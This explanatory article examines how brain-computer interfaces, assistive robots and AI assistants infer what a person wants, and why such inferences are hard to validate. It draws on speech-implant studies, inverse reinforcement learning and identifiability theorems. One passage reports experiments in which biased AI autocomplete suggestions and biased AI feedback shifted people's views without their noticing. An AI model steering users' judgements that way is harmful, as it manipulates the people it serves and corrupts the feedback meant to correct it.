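# Validating Inferred Intent When the Person Cannot Check the Inference

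## What is an inference about intent, and when can a person not check it?

Intent inference means estimating what a person wants to do or say from indirect evidence, such as brain activity, movements, choices or a loosely worded request. Speech implants, assistive robots and AI assistants all rely on it. The system acts on its guess, and the person it serves, whom researchers call the principal, usually notices and corrects a bad one. Everyday use depends on these corrections, but some people cannot make them.

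*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body, who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Electrodes record his brain activity as he tries to speak, and a learned model called a decoder estimates what he meant and puts the words on a screen. One sentence it produced, "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", is passable English, but he marked it "incorrect". He can also repair a sentence by looking at buttons on the screen.

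*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man whose ALS was more advanced. He had lost reliable control of every muscle, including those that move the eyes, which clinicians call the completely locked-in state. He spelled about one character a minute by raising or lowering the firing rate of a few neurons to mean yes or no. If the software chose the wrong letter, he could not reject it by looking at a button or shaking his head.

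### Intent and its neighbours

Intent here means what the person wants to bring about or to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes three forms: intending to do something later, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing a thing intentionally. Decoders and assistants are mostly built to infer the first two, such as the drink someone is about to ask for or the point of the sentence they are attempting.

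The signal is the evidence that the system observes, and it can be present without intent or absent despite it. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) reports that merely hearing speech can falsely activate a speech interface, even when the person has no wish to speak. The opposite seems to have happened to the locked-in man. When the researchers asked him to attempt or imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, they found no consistent neural response, though he may well have been trying. He produced a signal they could use only when they let him hear his own firing rate as a tone, starting on the 86th day after surgery.

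Behaviour is also a signal, but even a full record of it is not the intent. *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) recounts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective changes the list. A decoder is in the detective's position because its output must change if it doesn't match the person's intent. Unlike the detective, who can look into the basket, the decoder cannot observe the intent directly.

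Intent differs from both preference and instruction. Suppose a woman drinks tea most afternoons. This behaviour suggests a general preference for tea. Today she intends to drink water because she has a pill to swallow, but if she says "the usual, please" out of habit, her instruction points to tea. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences (those that a person's behaviour discloses) as separate targets for an AI system, each with its own problems. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for. Revealed preferences can mislead because people sometimes choose things that harm them, or learn to want less because they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks, which may neither benefit the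 person nor reflect what they value. Gabriel adds that intentions can themselves be misinformed or harmful, so a system that inferred them perfectly might still serve someone badly. Whether the system has inferred them correctly is a separate and difficult question.

### Tea or water

Suppose the woman cannot speak and a robot fetches her drinks. The robot's software uses data from past afternoons to estimate a probability of 0.8 that she wants tea and 0.2 that she wants water. These probabilities are the prior, the system's estimate before it receives any signal. A decoder then reads her brain activity. Whichever drink she wants, the decoder reports it 70% of the time and the other drink 30% of the time. These percentages give the likelihood, the probability of each reading given the drink she wants.

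The decoder reports "water". Either she wants water and the decoder got it right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or she wants tea and the decoder got it wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The posterior, the probability once the reading is in, is the first as a share of the two together:

P(water | "water") = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) ≈ 0.37

Tea is still the more probable goal, at 0.63, so the robot serves tea. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) calls the hidden goal "latent intent" and describes committing to the most probable goal as the standard rule in brain–computer interfaces and in robots that share control with a user.

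A second reading can change the outcome. If the decoder reports "water" again, and its errors on the two readings are independent, the two products become 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 and 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. The posterior probability of water rises to about 0.58, and the woman gets water. Kim and colleagues also assume independence in their proofs. If a common cause, such as tiredness or a shifted electrode, affects both readings, the second raises the probability by less than it would if the errors were independent. If the second only repeats the first, the posterior stays at 0.37.

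The robot's rule is reasonable. With a single reading, it picks tea whatever the decoder's output (a "tea" reading puts the probability of tea at 0.90), so it is right on 80% of afternoons, whereas following the decoder would make it right on 70%. But it is wrong every time she wants water. Someone who saw only the 80% figure might take it as evidence that the robot responds to her brain activity, when that activity has had no effect on which drink it brings.

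Real decoders rely on priors in much the same way. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that 61.5% of characters were correct from neural activity alone, and 73.1% once the researchers added a language model, which scores short runs of text by how common they are. These figures come from a single session and have wide error margins, but the improvement is what one would expect. The prior removes errors from ordinary sentences, but it can pull an unusual sentence towards what people usually say, and the result will still read fluently.

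### Five ways in which checking fails

A woman who gets the wrong drink can normally send it back. This check on an inference about what she wanted fails when she can't send the drink back, or when sending it back or keeping it is no longer much evidence of what she wanted.

1. There is no channel for objecting. The locked-in man last managed to communicate with an eye-movement system in February 2019. Surgeons implanted the electrodes in March, and he began to spell freely on the 106th day after the operation. In between, anyone who arranged his pillow or his clothes was guessing at what he wanted. On day 161 he spelled that he wanted his head always straight, and on day 244 that he wanted socks but no shirt for the night. Even the presence of someone to ask can be in doubt: according to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, diagnosing consciousness in this state is clinically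 impossible or comes very late. Claims to have opened a channel have met doubt as well, as when Spüler (2019), in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, disputed earlier results.

2. The objection passes through the same decoder. The man's speller had a "delete" option, and he selected it exactly as he selected a letter, through the yes/no reading of his firing rates. In the training trials just before spelling, that reading matched the target in 86.6% of cases. A fault that garbles the letter can therefore garble the deletion too, and a missing complaint may mean only that the complaint did not get through. The user of the speech implant faces a milder version. His gaze goes through a separate eye tracker, but he can also make corrections with a cursor that takes its signal from the same electrodes as his speech. Card and colleagues note that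 he typically kept to gaze in that part of the interface.

3. The person cannot judge the result. Some implants for Parkinson's disease read a pattern of brain activity and adjust their electrical stimulation to it. A patient can feel a tremor get worse, but cannot tell from the tremor whether the device misread the pattern or the disease has advanced. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that neither patient nor clinician can inspect why a deep network made a given stimulation decision, and that a controller which keeps learning could drift silently away from its tested behaviour. It offers this as a risk and documents no case. The device estimates a symptom here, not a wish, but someone who asks an AI assistant for a computer program and cannot read code is in much the same spot.

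4. The check comes after an irreversible act. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, describe an earlier stage of the same man's speech implant. The software treated a sentence as finished after six seconds without speech, or sooner if he pressed a button with his eyes, and a computer voice read finished sentences aloud. He marked a sentence right or wrong once it was final. That mark is useful to the engineers, but it does not take back anything a listener has already heard. Brain stimulators leave even less room, since *Superintelligence, Superintimate* puts their decision loop at under ten milliseconds. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, saw the general problem in 1960. As Gabriel quotes him, people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it.

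5. The system has influenced the judgement itself. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, had people write about social questions while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, the views people gave in a survey afterwards had moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. If such a system then asked its user "is this what you think?", a sincere yes would be weak evidence of what the user thought before.

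The fifth failure can look like success. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Changing one's mind after a second opinion is often reasonable, but it means that an answer given before the person sees the system's guess is a better check than agreement afterwards.

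### Ground truth, and why confidence cannot replace it

Each of these failures leaves the tester without ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system under test. Researchers usually supply it through a cued task, in which they show a sentence, the person attempts to say it, and any difference between the sentence and the output is an error. Free conversation has no script. In their 2024 report, Card and colleagues examined 1,189 sentences that the man had composed himself and could confirm the intended words for 925 of them, or 77.8%. They asked him, looked at the context, and examined the decoder's own probabilities for each speech sound, which are not independent of the decoder. The error rate on the confirmed sentences was 3.7% of words, which the researchers say their selection may have inflated. In one session he confirmed all 43 sentences, and the rate was 2.5%.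 The error rate for the 264 unconfirmed sentences is unknown.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes decoders for silently imagined sentences, trained on recordings of participants who were cued to imagine sentences. The cue specifies what a participant should have imagined, but nobody else can observe whether the participant did so.

Decoders can usually attach a probability to their answers, but a high probability can't replace missing confirmation, because it is calculated from the same assumptions that need checking. In the robot example, if an electrode has degraded so that the decoder is right only half the time, two "water" readings still give 0.58 by the robot's arithmetic. The real probability that she wants water is still 0.2, because the readings are now no better than coin flips. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* lists fatigue, changes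 of medication and worn electrodes as conditions under which a decoder may assign high confidence to an output that the person did not intend.

One can require the robot's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, she should want water on 58% of the occasions when the robot computes 0.58 for water. Checking this requires a record of what she wanted on those occasions, which is again ground truth.

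Whether an estimate is right is a separate question from whether anyone can show that it is. The people who dressed the locked-in man before he could spell may often have been right about what he wanted, but they had no way to show it. A good test record also doesn't show that the sentence now on the screen is correct. The speech implant decoded more than 99% of words correctly when its user read from prompts. Across 183,060 sentences in his own conversations, he rated 53.3% as completely correct without repair. The gap looks larger than it is because the first figure counts words and the second counts whole sentences, some of them very long. But Card and colleagues say that accuracy in conversation was not consistently as high as in the prompted sessions.

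Sometimes a person may not yet have a complete intent to infer. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial, with details that people fill in later. A woman who wants "a drink" may not have decided whether she wants tea or water, and asking her may prompt her to decide.

When a definite goal does exist, researchers measure the harm to performance from a wrong guess as regret, which Kim and colleagues define as the gap between how the system performed and how it would have performed had it known the true goal. They can calculate regret exactly in their simulated reaching task because the software draws the goal at random, but at the bedside only the patient knows the true goal.

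## How do learned systems work out a goal from behaviour or brain signals?

A decoder learns from examples that pair a signal with the goal behind it. The people who build decoders cannot observe the goal directly, so they assume that someone steering a robot mostly makes sensible moves, that someone moving a cursor is aiming at the target on the screen, or that someone attempting to speak is attempting the sentence in front of her. The rest of the method is calculation, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the assumption.

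### Two moves to the left

Suppose the woman who may want tea or water steers the robot with a joystick. The tea is on the left and the water is on the right. The software has no record of her habits this time, so each drink starts with a probability of 0.5. She pushes left twice, and the software must estimate how strongly that points to tea.

The usual answer rests on a model of choice that researchers call noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

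P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The value measures how much an action helps with the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The software divides by the total over all available actions so the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. With β at 0 she acts at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best action, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959.

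Researchers use the model partly because it is simple, but there is also a theoretical case for it. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation in which a person starts out indifferent between her options and can make only a limited effort, set by β, to find out which are good. The formula describes the best she can do within that limit.

Let a left move be worth 1 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants water, and a right move the reverse. If β is 2, someone who wants tea pushes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and someone who wants water pushes left with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule then works as it did for the decoder's readings:

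P(tea | left, left) = (0.5 × 0.88²) / (0.5 × 0.88² + 0.5 × 0.12²) ≈ 0.98

If β is 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the same two moves give tea a posterior of only 0.73. Each left move multiplies the odds on tea by e to the power β, so she would need eight left moves at β = 0.5 to reach the posterior that two give at β = 2.

The software's confidence therefore depends on β, which nobody measured. If her real β is 0.5 and the software uses 2, it computes a 98% probability that she wants tea when the true probability is 73%. It will serve the wrong drink about fifteen times as often as it predicts.

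Two moves are far too few to show how consistent she is. A longer record would help, but doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from her moves whether she is careless and wants the drink a lot or careful and wants it only a little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a "calibration reward function", a task where the researchers already know what each option is worth to the person.

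When β has to be guessed, a low guess seems safer than a high one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating β is particularly harmful. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong values of β in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, with simulated people who ranged from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, the method did best when it was deliberately set to treat the person as less rational than they were. The joystick example suggests why. One slip to the right gives water a probability of 0.88 at β = 2 but only 0.62 at β = 0.5, where later moves can easily outweigh it. However, a low β also makes the robot slow.

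Changing β can't describe every way people depart from the best action. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person in a gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. She sees at most four steps ahead, so the top reward is out of view and she heads for the bottom one. Software that models her as noisily rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed inference far more than correctly modelled irrationality did.

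*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found, more encouragingly, that a noisily rational model can approximate many systematic biases if the software learns β from the person. The two results may be compatible. *Human irrationality* fixed β at 10 in its comparison, so some of the damage may have come from setting β too high rather than from the form of the model.

### When nobody can list the goals

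In the joystick example, the designer wrote down both goals. In many tasks, the designer can't list what people care about, let alone give each item a value. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those values by searching for a reward function that would explain people's behaviour. A reward function is a numerical description of how good each outcome is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

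Suppose a carer walks around the rug with the tea every day, although the way across it is shorter. The software starts with a trial reward function, perhaps one that only penalises time. It calculates how likely a noisily rational person with that reward function would be to take the carer's route, and the probability is low. It then adjusts the reward function, for instance by adding a penalty for stepping on the rug, until the observed route becomes probable. The robot can use the adjusted reward function in a room it has no demonstrations for, where copying the carer's steps would be useless.

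According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward function for an artificial agent. They thought a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a list of what to do in each situation. Engineers have since used the method to predict trajectories and guide self-driving vehicles.

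Learned systems make up for the missing ground truth by treating the demonstrator as an expert, whose behaviour reveals what is worth doing because she is already good at it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the earlier work that allowed for uncertain or suboptimal people assumed their way of acting was fixed over time. That assumption fits a carer who has made tea for years, but it fits poorly for someone in her first week with a joystick or an implant, whose early moves may reflect her unfamiliarity with the device more than what she wants.

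### Aiming at the target

For movement, researchers can sometimes record the movement itself and use it to label the brain signals. A healthy monkey reaches with its own arm while electrodes record its neurons, and the decoder learns which activity goes with which movement. This assumes that the arm went where the monkey meant it to go. A paralysed person cannot make these arm movements, so the training labels must come from another source.

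The best-known solution is ReFIT, the "recalibrated feedback intention-trained" Kalman filter. A Kalman filter is a standard algorithm that estimates motion by weighing its own prediction against the latest noisy measurement, here the firing of neurons. *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning* (Merel, Carlson and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. The subject first makes ordinary reaches, which train an initial filter, and then uses that filter to move a cursor to targets, usually with many errors. Training on these sessions unchanged would teach the decoder to repeat its mistakes, so ReFIT changes the labels first.

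Say the target is directly to the right, and the decoder moves the cursor up and to the right at 10 centimetres a second. The new training data label the neural activity from that moment "10 centimetres a second, straight to the right". If the cursor is already inside the target, the label is zero, because the designers assume the subject wants it to stay there. They then recalibrate the filter on the relabelled data. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter*, which applied the method to monkeys moving a virtual hand, used about 200 trials for this step. The recalibration used the target positions, but during control the decoder had to work from neural activity without them.

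*Human motor decoding from neural signals*, a review, calls the new labels a "pseudo-ground truth". Their speed comes from the decoder's own output, and their direction comes from the target chosen by the experimenter. Using the target means the labels don't just repeat the decoder's output, but it also limits the method to sessions in which someone other than the user sets the target.

*Less is more* explains that ReFIT treats the cursor's position as known with complete accuracy, because the subject can see it on the screen. That assumption is reasonable for a monkey in front of a monitor, but less so for a person who can no longer direct her eyes.

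Merel and colleagues showed that ReFIT is a case of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert who shows the right action in each situation. The learner is the decoder, and the expert is a calculation they call an "intention-oracle". It takes the cursor's position and the target and returns the movement a person ought to want at that instant. The decoder is not given the target, so it has to get that information from the neural activity.

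In Merel and colleagues' general procedure, the subject makes a reach with the current decoder, and an oracle supplies the correct movement at every moment. The software pairs these movements with the brain signals recorded at the same time, adds the pairs to the stored data, and recalibrates the decoder before the next reach. The process is repeated because a poor decoder takes the cursor to odd places, and the data need to include examples of how to get back. Merel and colleagues also proved that, under simplifying conditions, if every recalibration uses all the data so far, the total excess error over the best fixed decoder grows only with the logarithm of the number of reaches. The average excess per reach therefore shrinks towards zero.

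"Error" in that proof means distance from the oracle, so the proof holds whether or not the oracle matches the person's intent. Merel and colleagues examined mismatches between the two. If the intended movement always differs from the oracle's by the same rotation, the decoder learns to undo the rotation. The cursor reaches the target as well as before, although every movement differs from the one the person intended. If the intent varies at random around the oracle's answer, performance falls gradually. They did not simulate a third kind of mismatch, in which the oracle is wrong in a way that depends on the position of the arm or cursor, but they speculate that a moderate amount would be no worse than random variation.

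These were all simulations, using a cursor and a model of a monkey's arm with 26 joint angles. In the basic runs, the oracle both generated the simulated neural activity and labelled it, so the simulated user's intent was guaranteed to match what the designers assumed. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that every method of this family goes wrong if the user isn't engaged in the task or means something else. If a patient looks away from the target to watch her daughter come in, the method still labels her as aiming at the target.

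### A goal apart from the movement

In ReFIT the intent is a velocity, which the decoder estimates many times a second. But the woman with the tea wants a cup, not a sequence of velocities. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether one short reading of brain activity could supply the goal while a robot handled the movement.

One study used existing recordings from monkeys with electrodes in the motor areas of the brain. In the main recording, a monkey reached for targets in a maze on a screen, and the researchers grouped the targets into seven directions. A neural network estimated the direction from one second of activity in 182 recorded units. It was right on 90.6% of 449 trials not used in training, compared with 14.3% expected from random guessing. The researchers labelled each trial with the direction of the cued target, assuming that the monkey aimed at it.

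A decoder could get a high score of this kind by reading the goal or by reading only the direction of the hand, since the two match when the hand goes straight to the target. A second maze recording from the same monkey helps to separate these explanations. In 79% of its trials, the maze had barriers or distracting targets, so the hand often had to set off in a different direction from the goal. The monkey had 96 electrodes in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, and 96 in the primary motor cortex, which is more directly involved in carrying them out.

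Before the signal to move, activity from the premotor area correctly predicted the goal in 59.2% of test trials, and activity from the primary motor area did so in 31.4%. Around the start of the movement, accuracy rose to 97.2% and 90.1%. In a finer analysis of the period after the movement began, accuracy over all trials was 91.6% for the premotor area and 85.0% for the primary motor area. The premotor area's advantage was only 2.5 percentage points on the 490 straight reaches, where goal and movement coincide, compared with 8.5 points on 490 trials drawn at random. This pattern would be expected if the premotor area continued to represent the goal while the hand went around a barrier.

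Li and colleagues conclude that the primary motor area follows the ongoing movement instead. Their data support this half of the claim less well, because activity in the primary motor area still indicated the goal in most trials and was no better than premotor activity at indicating the hand's initial direction (79.0% against 80.3%). Li and colleagues also say that the comparison rests on one session with one animal.

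The researchers then connected the decoded goal to a simulated robot arm. Three coloured cubes lay in three of the seven directions. The robot's control software had learned from demonstrations in which each layout appeared with each cube as the target, so the camera images alone gave only a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. The software read the neural activity once, at the start, and the robot then worked from its cameras and joint positions. The robot lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 new scenes, and in 107 of 132 when the researchers added more scenes.

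To find out whether the neural activity was responsible, they replaced it with activity from a trial with a different target and left everything else unchanged. The robot never lifted the original cube in any of the 30 scenes. Sixteen of the scenes had another cube in the substituted direction. The robot followed that direction in 13 of these and lifted nothing in the other three. The drinks robot from the tea-and-water example would fail this test because it brings tea whichever single reading it gets.

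The robot did not always complete the grasp when the decoder identified the right goal. In 114 scenes, signals from both brain areas gave the correct direction, but the robot completed 91 grasps with the premotor signal and 63 with the primary motor signal. Decoder accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often the person would get the cup.

No animal or person was controlling the robot. The recordings and the robot's demonstrations came from separate sources, and Li and colleagues matched them by direction. The design reads the goal once and keeps it, so it can't register a change if a person at home changes her mind halfway. The decoder also needs fresh labels, which have to come from someone who knows the right answer on each trial. When it was trained on three sessions and tested on a fourth, its accuracy was 71.0% to 87.3%. Adding ten labelled trials per direction from the new day raised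 the range to 82.9%–90.8%.

### From brain activity to a sentence

A speech decoder has to choose among far more than seven possibilities, and most systems do this in stages. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman with ALS who could still make sounds but no longer speak intelligibly.

The first stage turns neural activity into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each phoneme. To train it, the researchers showed the participant 260 to 480 sentences on a monitor each day of testing and asked her to attempt them. By the last day, they had collected data for 10,850 sentences.

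The sentence on the monitor specifies which phonemes she should have attempted and in what order, but not when. Without intelligible speech, nobody can mark when an "m" began. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the timings that would produce the right order. The ground truth is the cued sentence, plus the assumption that she attempted all of it and nothing else.

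In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption matters more in some experiments than in others. When a person listens to a recording, the recording supplies both the words and their timing. When she produces language silently, the researchers have to separate the content they want to decode from the cue that prompted it. If the sentence stays on the screen while she imagines saying it, a decoder could score well by picking up her reading rather than her imagined speech.

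In the second stage, the software looks for words that fit the phonemes, and a language model helps it to choose the sentence. *Brain-to-text*, an early system that recorded from the surface of the brain, gives the rule in its simplest form. The software selects the word sequence W that makes this product largest, where X is the neural recording:

p(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the likelihood, how well the recording fits the words, and the second is the prior.

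Suppose the woman attempts to say "I want the pan". Willett and colleagues found that their decoder tended to confuse phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways, and the vowels of "pan" and "pen" are close. Suppose also that the recording fits "pan" four times as well as "pen", but the language model's prior makes "I want the pen" twelve times as probable as "I want the pan". Combining the two makes "pen" three times as probable as "pan", so the screen shows "I want the pen", although the neural evidence favoured "pan".

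Willett and colleagues' results show how much the prior contributes. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, their system got 19.7% of phonemes and 23.8% of words wrong. When they later ran the same neural data through a better language model, word errors fell to 17.4%, while phoneme errors stayed at 19.7% because the phoneme-decoding stage had not changed. With a vocabulary of only 50 words, phoneme errors were slightly higher, at 21.4%, yet only 9.1% of words were wrong. A short list is a very strong prior because it gives every word outside it a probability of zero, so the system cannot output those words however strong the neural evidence is.

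They argue that good decoding did not rely too heavily on the language model, since the network often produced sensible strings of phonemes by itself. The network got four out of five phonemes right, which is a real signal, but if its errors were independent, it would get only about 42% of four-phoneme words entirely right. Roughly 76% of the words on the screen were correct, and the language model accounts for much of the difference. The test sentences came from recorded telephone conversations, so this measures how much the language model helps with ordinary talk.

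Later systems have added more language models. The speech implant that Card and colleagues described in 2024 used three in succession, one to build words and two to settle on a sentence. They state that neural activity was the only input to these stages, and they found no sign that sound had leaked into the recordings. This excludes one kind of outside help, but the models' expectations came from other data. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes building the first language model in its system from a large collection of web text. The prior in such a system reflects what other people tend to write, and it includes the user's own habits only if somebody adds them. Card and colleagues' participant could at least spell out words missing from the vocabulary, such as unusual names.

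### Acting before the goal is certain

A robot that helps someone reach for a cup has to move while it is still working out which cup she wants, whereas a speech decoder can wait until the end of a sentence before settling on the words. The person's commands and the robot's own planning jointly control the robot, an arrangement engineers call shared autonomy.

Many early systems predicted the most probable goal and assisted with it, giving more help as confidence in the prediction rose. When several objects stand close together, confidence may stay low for most of the reach. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) notes that most such systems gave no help while the goal was unknown. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell had the robot act on all the possible goals at once.

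Their software keeps a probability for each goal and updates it from the joystick with a noisily rational model, in which inputs become exponentially less probable the more costly they are for a goal. For every move open to the robot, it then computes the expected remaining cost:

expected cost of a move = sum over goals of P(goal) × remaining cost if that is the goal

Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that the person wants tea and 0.4 that she wants water. If both cups are on the far side of the table, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the robot can start at once. If the hand is directly between the cups, no move brings it closer to both, and the robot has to wait for her to push one way.

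To keep the calculation manageable, the software plans as if the true goal will become known at the next moment, so it never acts just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user gives input continuously. This approach would be a poor fit for the locked-in man, who took about a minute to choose a character.

The update step goes wrong if it counts the robot's own movement as evidence of the user's goal. Earlier methods estimated the goal from the hand's starting and current positions, but once the robot is helping, it causes part of that movement. In the earlier example of two moves to the left, with β at 2, tea has a probability of 0.88 after she pushes left once. If the robot then moves left by itself and the software counts that as a second push, the probability rises to 0.98, although she has done nothing more. Javdani and colleagues prevented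 this feedback loop by computing the probabilities from the user's inputs only.

Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used the system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. They were faster and needed less joystick input than with an older predict-and-blend method. Yet they tended to prefer the older method, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (the older method) to 7 (the new one), though this preference was not statistically significant in so small a group. One participant said the new system was a little faster but disliked the feeling that it had a mind of its own.

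Recordings of participants' joystick movements suggest two reasons for caution about the model. Some participants let the robot do most of the steering and only nudged it towards the right object, whereas the model assumes that people steer as if no help were coming. Others steered against the robot. In one such case, the researchers calculated what the robot would have done had it been given the true goal, and the participant's input sometimes opposed that too, so the robot would have been heading for the right object in a way the participant didn't want. The designers had written the cost function by hand, and it described the goal better than the way to reach it.

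*Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does without both a list of goals and hand-written cost functions. In the main experiment, 12 people steered through a simulated space with their eyes, and a webcam converted their gaze into a noisy signal of 128 numbers. The method's ground truth is a single report of success or failure, which the user gives at the end of each attempt. From these reports, the method learns a compact summary of what the user seems to have wanted.

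At first the network could predict success from where the attempt had ended, without using its estimate of the user's intent. Gao and colleagues then paired the places from one attempt with the inferred intent from another and labelled those pairs as failures, so that place alone no longer predicted success. With this correction among others, participants reached their goals more often than with a simple directional interface. The method doesn't require a designer to specify what people might want, but the user must be able to see where she ended up and report whether she meant to go there.

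## Can enough data settle what a person wants?

A system that watches someone for long enough may learn to predict almost everything she does and still be wrong about what she wants, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. More data reduces noise but can't separate two explanations that predict exactly the same data.

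### Why the carer avoids the rug

Take the carer who walks around the rug with the tea. Suppose the software knows what she would do in every situation, and that she always does what is best by her own lights. Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that even this isn't enough to identify her reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result as a condition that any reward function must meet to fit the behaviour. In simplified notation, it is:

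P V ≥ Pₐ V, for every action a

V is the total future reward she can expect from each situation if she carries on as usual. P V is what she can expect after her own next action, and Pₐ V is what she can expect if she takes action a instead. The condition is that she never gains by switching, and infinitely many reward functions can meet it. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because both sides are then zero, so her going around the rug is consistent with her caring about nothing.

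Amin and Singh distinguish harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 changes only the scale. This ambiguity is harmless, even though no behaviour in any environment could distinguish the two sets of rewards.

Even years of watching the carer won't show why she walks around the rug. She may dislike stepping on it, with a penalty of 1 each time. Or she may mind only spilling the tea, with a penalty of 10, and expect to trip and spill it one time in ten. The expected penalty for crossing is 1 either way, so she goes around the rug every day. But if someone tapes the rug flat and she then walks across it, she minded the spilling. A robot that never trips needs to know her reason, because it should cross the rug if she minds only spilling and avoid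 it if she dislikes stepping on it.

Amin and Singh proved that a learner who can set up any environment with the same situations and actions can remove all ambiguity of this second kind with a small number of experiments. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step works nearly as well as the best strategy. No experiment can rule out the zero reward function, so they require a correct answer only when the person has preferences.

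This works for a psychologist who can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but a patient's life is harder to rearrange. The proof also assumes that the person behaves optimally in every new environment. If the carer keeps going around the taped rug out of habit, the software will wrongly conclude that she dislikes stepping on it.

### One cup of tea, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption that people do what best satisfies their own preferences. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R, which represents her wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes her reasoning, habits and biases. A pair fits if p(R), the behaviour the planner produces from R, matches what she does. They also assume that the observer already knows what she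 would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples takes tea whenever she can choose between tea and water. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of water | What she takes | What a robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the drink she values most | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the drink she values least | −1 | 1 | Tea | Water |
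| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

All three pairs predict every cup she will ever take, yet they imply different instructions for a robot. It is implausible that a person is anti-rational in everything, but something like it is common in a single choice. She may want to cut down on tea and still reach for it every afternoon out of habit.

Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can be defined to produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, a name for theorems showing that no method can succeed without assumptions. New environments won't necessarily help as they did with the rug, because the planner can be defined to produce her behaviour there too.

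The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the loss compared with knowing the true goal. For any way a system might act, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible:

largest regret of this system ≥ ½ × largest regret of any system

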